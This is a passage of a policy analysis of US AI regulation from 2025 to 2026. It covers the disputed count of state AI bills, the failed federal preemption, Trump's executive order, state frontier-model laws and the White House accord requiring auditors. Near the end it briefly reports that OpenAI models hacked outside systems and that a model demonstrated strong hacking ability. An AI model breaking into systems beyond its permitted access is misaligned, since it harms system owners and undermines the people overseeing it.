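Population growth explains much of the widening gap between the American and European economies. Between 1993 and 2024 the American population grew from about 260 million to 340 million, or 31%, while that of today's EU members grew by about 7%. Even if output per person had grown equally fast on both sides, the American economy would have grown 22% relative to the European one (1.31 ÷ 1.07). Draghi's report found that the gap in output per person, at common prices, was 34% in 2023, but it was already 31% in 2002.

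The EU's changing membership has little effect on the American gain. When the EU was formed in November 1993, it had twelve members, including Britain, and their combined output was about $7 trillion. Sixteen countries have joined since and Britain has left, and the two changes roughly cancel out. If Britain is counted in both years, the EU leads by 13% at the start and the United States leads by 26% at the end, so the American gain is about the same.

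The United States has therefore grown faster than the EU, though by much less than Cruz's figures suggest. He has a point about technology, since Draghi also attributes almost all of the divergence in productivity to that sector. But Europe did not generally require internet businesses to get prior approval. Its E-Commerce Directive of 2000 forbade member states to demand it from online services, and protected hosting companies from liability for much of what their users posted. Europe's data protection law of 1995 was stricter than anything in America and required many companies to notify a regulator before processing personal data, so the rules did impose some burden. Cruz would need to show that this burden held Europe back more than its divided capital markets and other older handicaps did.

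Shale makes the calculation harder still. Regulation played a part, since France banned hydraulic fracturing in 2011, but geology and private ownership of mineral rights also favoured American drillers. Cruz did not estimate how much of the 50% came from shale and how much from technology.

### A thousand bills

The second figure is a count of proposed rules. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) puts it at "over 1,000 different AI bills" and says they create a patchwork of requirements. David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI, cited the same figure at the time and added that more than 100 had passed. "You've got 50 states running in 50 different directions," he said, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Executive Order to Combat State AI Regulation* (2025).

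The figure is accurate as a count of bills introduced. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which serves lawmakers in all the states, tracked 1,033 in 2025. MultiState, which tracks legislation for corporate clients, found 1,136. *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (MultiState, 2025) explains the firm's method. MultiState counted anything related to AI, including budget items, study groups, self-driving cars and facial recognition. It also counted some proposals twice, because New York and several other states introduce the same bill in both chambers.

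Other organisations used narrower definitions. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a data policy think tank, looked for bills that could affect companies building or using AI. FPF's *The State of State AI* (2025) left out bills that only mention AI in passing, changes to criminal law, and bills on subjects such as elections, housing and public education. A fourth count, in Brookings' *How different states are approaching AI*, stopped in late June 2025.

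| Count for 2025 | Introduced | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| MultiState | 1,136 | 136 |
| NCSL | 1,033 | about 100 |
| Brookings, to 27 June | 260 | 22 |
| Future of Privacy Forum | 210 | 20 |

FPF's 20 included nine bills that still needed a governor's signature, and California's governor later vetoed three of them.

Most of the laws that passed place no duties on AI companies. MultiState found that 65 of its 136 dealt with deepfakes, usually by punishing the people who make or spread them, and that 19 applied only to government's own use of AI. Only 26 placed duties on private developers or users of AI, and 15 of those covered a single trade or use, such as health insurance or food delivery. One bill in 44 therefore became a law with duties for companies. FPF's supplement, *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), classified the NCSL's bills and found that about 30% would have imposed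 any duty on industry.

During the 2025 debate in Congress, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, reviewed the state AI bills. In *Mythbusting the supposed 1,000+ AI state bills*, he estimated that about 40% were not really about AI and that some 90% of the rest placed no specific requirements on developers. He doubted that more than about 40 proposals a year mattered for the most advanced models. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, also thought that only a few dozen of the bills were substantive regulation, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2025).

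Conservatives who want state laws to survive have made the same point. Jared Hayden of the Institute for Family Studies, which promotes marriage and family life, examined 276 AI-related laws that states passed from 2023 to 2025. He found that 33 of them, in 12 states, regulated developers or companies using AI (*Patchwork or Consensus?*, 2026). FPF, using its own method, found 27 laws in 14 states over the same period. By spring 2026, Sacks was citing 1,200 new bills.

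A supporter of federal rules can accept all this and answer that the number of laws is the wrong test. One strict law in a large state can bind every major developer, because none of them will build a separate model for California. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, told NPR in June 2026 that he saw "a creep of blue state laws" (laws from states where Democrats dominate) turning into a national standard that nobody had voted on. States also define terms such as "frontier model" differently, which costs a start-up more, relative to its size, than it costs Google. This is a better argument than the count, and its supporters could prove it by listing the requirements that conflict, as Adler asked them to do.

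The count has another weakness as evidence that state rules will end America's lead. Sacks said a quarter of the bills were in California, New York and Illinois. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based in California. Companies may stay there for the engineers and investors despite the rules, but the most active legislatures have not driven the industry away so far.

### Ninety-nine to one

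The House of Representatives passed its ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws in May 2025, as part of a large budget bill. Republicans chose the budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. Senate rules limit such bills to provisions that affect federal money, so Cruz rewrote the ban as a condition for receiving federal broadband funds.

The Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank that opposed the ban, blames the ban's failure on this manoeuvre and on vague drafting that made it broader than Cruz's team said. Child safety mattered at least as much. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, had worked for years on laws to protect children online, and her state had passed an act protecting musicians' voices from AI imitation. She agreed with Cruz on a five-year version that had exceptions for both kinds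 of law, then backed out because she thought the exceptions were too weak. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban.

The 99 votes to remove the ban overstate the opposition to preemption, since Cruz himself voted for removal after his compromise collapsed. But the ban's supporters did not have the 50 votes they needed. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had written to Congress against the ban.

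Senators heard the thousand-bills figure throughout, and Adler describes it as central to the fight. The Carnegie Endowment's (2025) study of earlier preemption cases helps explain why the figure did not persuade them. Major preemption laws have usually had support from both parties, and differences among state laws have rarely been enough to justify one. Congress has also seldom displaced the states from a whole area of policy. The 2025 ban would have done so without replacing the state rules with federal ones.

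Republican leaders tried again in the autumn to pass preemption, using the annual defence bill. In December Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, conceded that the bill was not the "best place" for the measure, according to Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*.

### The order of December 2025

On 11 December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the commerce secretary to list the state AI laws that conflicted with national policy. States on the list could lose whatever was left of their share of a $42 billion federal broadband programme after they had paid for building networks. The order also asked for a draft federal law that would override state AI laws.

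Trump justified the order by the race with China. At the signing, he said companies needed "one source of approval or disapproval" and could not go to 50 (News From The States). He also noted that China had a central approval authority, according to The Washington Times (2025). The comparison offers little support for the case against regulation, since no American state required anything like China's compulsory filing for chatbots. California's SB 53, then the strictest law on advanced models, does not require developers to ask for permission.

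An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The law firm ZwillGen explained in *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) that state laws remained enforceable unless a court struck them down or Congress overrode them. Any effect in the first months would therefore be on state legislatures, which might have passed fewer or weaker laws for fear of lawsuits and lost money.

Scott Babwah Brennen, who directs a technology policy centre at New York University, looked for one in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026). His centre counts more kinds of law than MultiState does.

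| To 1 July | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI laws passed | 121 | 109 |
| States that passed at least one | 39 | 29 |
| Data-centre laws passed | 27 | 28 |

The number of laws fell by a tenth and the number of states passing them by a quarter. Brennen thinks the order may have kept some states from legislating, but the pattern doesn't show it clearly. Ten of the 21 states without a new law were still in session. States where Republicans held the governorship and both chambers were only slightly less likely to have passed a law (61%) than states where Democrats did (69%). The threat to broadband money should have had the most effect on states with the largest allocations, and on 1 July the states without new laws did have larger allocations on average ($921 million against $742 million). But Brennen calculates that a single new law in California, which everyone expected, would make the average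 higher for states with new laws.

The order may have had more influence on what the laws were about. It exempted child safety and data centres, the subjects on which states were busiest, from its attack on state rules. Fourteen new laws dealt with companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner, up from two the year before. Republican-controlled states passed eight of them. Broad laws against discrimination by algorithms, which the order singled out for criticism, almost disappeared. Colorado cut back the one it had passed in 2024, but it had already postponed that law in 2025, and its Democratic governor had asked for changes so that it would not hamper new technology. Chatbots would have drawn legislators' attention even without the exemption.

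### Three laws on advanced models

The administration most disliked state rules on frontier models, the most capable AI models. Three large states passed such laws, two of them after the order.

| Law | Signed | Main duties of the largest developers | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
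| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | Similar duties, and a yearly independent audit from 2028 | January 2027 |

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes New York's terms, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the audits are the first any state has required. A developer in all three states can write one framework, report every incident within 72 hours and hire one auditor. The laws are too similar to support Sacks's description of states running in 50 directions, although developers would have more work if many more states added their own variations.

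The argument about innovation did affect what these laws contain. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a tougher predecessor to SB 53, in September 2024. In his veto message, he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. When he signed SB 53 a year later, his office used the same figure in its announcement to show that the state could regulate AI and still lead in it. Because the figure accompanied both decisions, it probably didn't determine either.

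In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after Trump's order. She had first negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Industry had lobbied hard against the act. A political fund with more than $100 million in pledges, from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had chosen the act's sponsor, Alex Bores, as its first target in the congressional elections.

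### From preemption to auditors

By June 2026 the proposals in Congress had changed. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use them. California, New York and Illinois's laws on frontier AI would become federal law, and state attorneys general could still enforce them.

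In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, which the draft defines as a material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Fines could reach $1 million a day. This was a large shift towards regulation, because the House had voted a year earlier for ten years of preemption with no federal duties.

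Safety groups still objected. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" because it would turn the states' minimum standards into a national maximum. Party leaders greeted the draft "with a shrug", according to NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026).

The White House's approach to AI was also changing, for reasons that had little to do with state laws. Claude Mythos had shown in the spring how well a model could hack, and in early June the president ordered voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. The export controls on Anthropic's models followed within days. In September there was a run of AI safety failures, including OpenAI models that hacked outside systems. Basu (2026) called it the most alarming yet in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

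On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI division. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI of any kind. The one-page text calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", with outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it was only "a start".

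The accord had no dates until 3 December, when officials and the companies agreed on some. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
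| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of independent board members to review compliance |

The controls are meant to keep models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The promises are voluntary, and there is no deadline for an auditor to finish. Illinois will require much the same work by law from 2028. So an administration that had spent a year attacking state rules on frontier models was asking companies for something close to the strictest of those rules, without the penalties.

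### Why the president moved first

The tests for influence give different results for different figures. Neither the December order nor its fact sheet contains a national count of models, papers or patents. The thousand bills do appear in the fact sheet, but officials wrote it to defend a decision they had already made. Tech Policy Press reports that the signed order dropped claims from an earlier draft, which Sacks then repeated at the ceremony. If the count had been the reason for the order, lawyers would have had little reason to omit it.

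The count of state bills cannot explain Trump's general AI policy, because he ordered his officials to remove barriers to AI in January 2025, before most of that year's bills existed. But it could have encouraged him to apply that policy to the states. The count was already circulating in Congress when his July 2025 AI plan proposed withholding federal money from states with burdensome rules.

Congress provides a rough version of the exposure test. Its members heard the same figure and the warning about China from the same people, and did not pass a ban. Many of them may have believed the warning. In September 2026 the House speaker, Mike Johnson, used it against a different idea, a pause in AI development, saying that America would "lose our edge to China". But most members also had reasons to protect their own states' laws, and those reasons still applied whatever the statistics about China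 showed.

Much of the difference comes from what each institution needs in order to act. A president can sign an order quickly and leave the courts to decide its effect. A law needs both chambers and usually 60 senators, and preemption of state AI rules divided Republicans more than any other question about technology. Ruth Whittaker of the think tank Third Way wrote in *Tech Policy 2026 Look Ahead* that Republican governors were defending their states' rules against a president of their own party. Of the state AI bills that FPF followed in 2025, Republicans sponsored a quarter of those introduced but two-fifths of those that passed.

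Child safety gave state lawmakers a more persuasive argument than a ranking. The families of two teenagers, Sewell Setzer III and Adam Raine, had sued chatbot companies after the boys' suicides. Supporters of AI regulation could point to identifiable victims while their opponents had only a count, as in the drug-lag dispute of the 1970s. Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies told NPR that red states such as Texas, Florida and Utah had led in holding technology companies to account while Congress "fiddled". The administration seems to have recognized how persuasive the issue was, since it exempted child safety from its order after the 2025 ban failed partly over that subject.

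Company lobbying is the strongest rival explanation for the order. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* notes that technology companies had largely opposed state rules, especially in California and New York. The order gave them much of what they wanted. But they also lobbied Congress and the states, with much less success. Lobbying probably worked best on the president because he already agreed, and because few laws in states that supported him were at stake in a dispute he framed as one with California and Colorado. The public evidence does not separate the companies' influence from his own views.

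The hacking incidents of 2026 are the best test of how much the race argument could sway the White House. The administration stopped Anthropic from supplying its newest models to foreigners, and then asked six companies to hire auditors, whereas fear of China alone would have made each new American capability a reason to speed up. The argument still shaped the form of the response. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that JD Vance, the vice president, stressed on the day of the accord that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

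### After the midterms

Congress left Washington in September without passing an AI safety law. The only measure with a realistic chance of passing before the elections was a weak one on AI's electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). Democrats had little reason to hurry because they expected to gain seats.

Democrats won both chambers in November and will control them from January 2027. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to survive, but think a federal standard and tougher oversight have become possible. Juan Londoño (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also sees an opening for federal legislation. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, he writes that members want heavy regulation, but that any bill must get past a president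 who prefers a light touch and can veto it.

Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, and Democrats cannot reach that without many Republicans. A law that the president signs will therefore probably contain some preemption. The June draft is one possible bargain, giving Democrats federal safety duties and the White House three years without state laws on model development. Since June, though, the White House has obtained promises of auditors and safety teams without Congress, and Illinois has joined California and New York in imposing legal duties on frontier developers. Both sides now need a compromise less than they did when Obernolte and Trahan wrote the draft.
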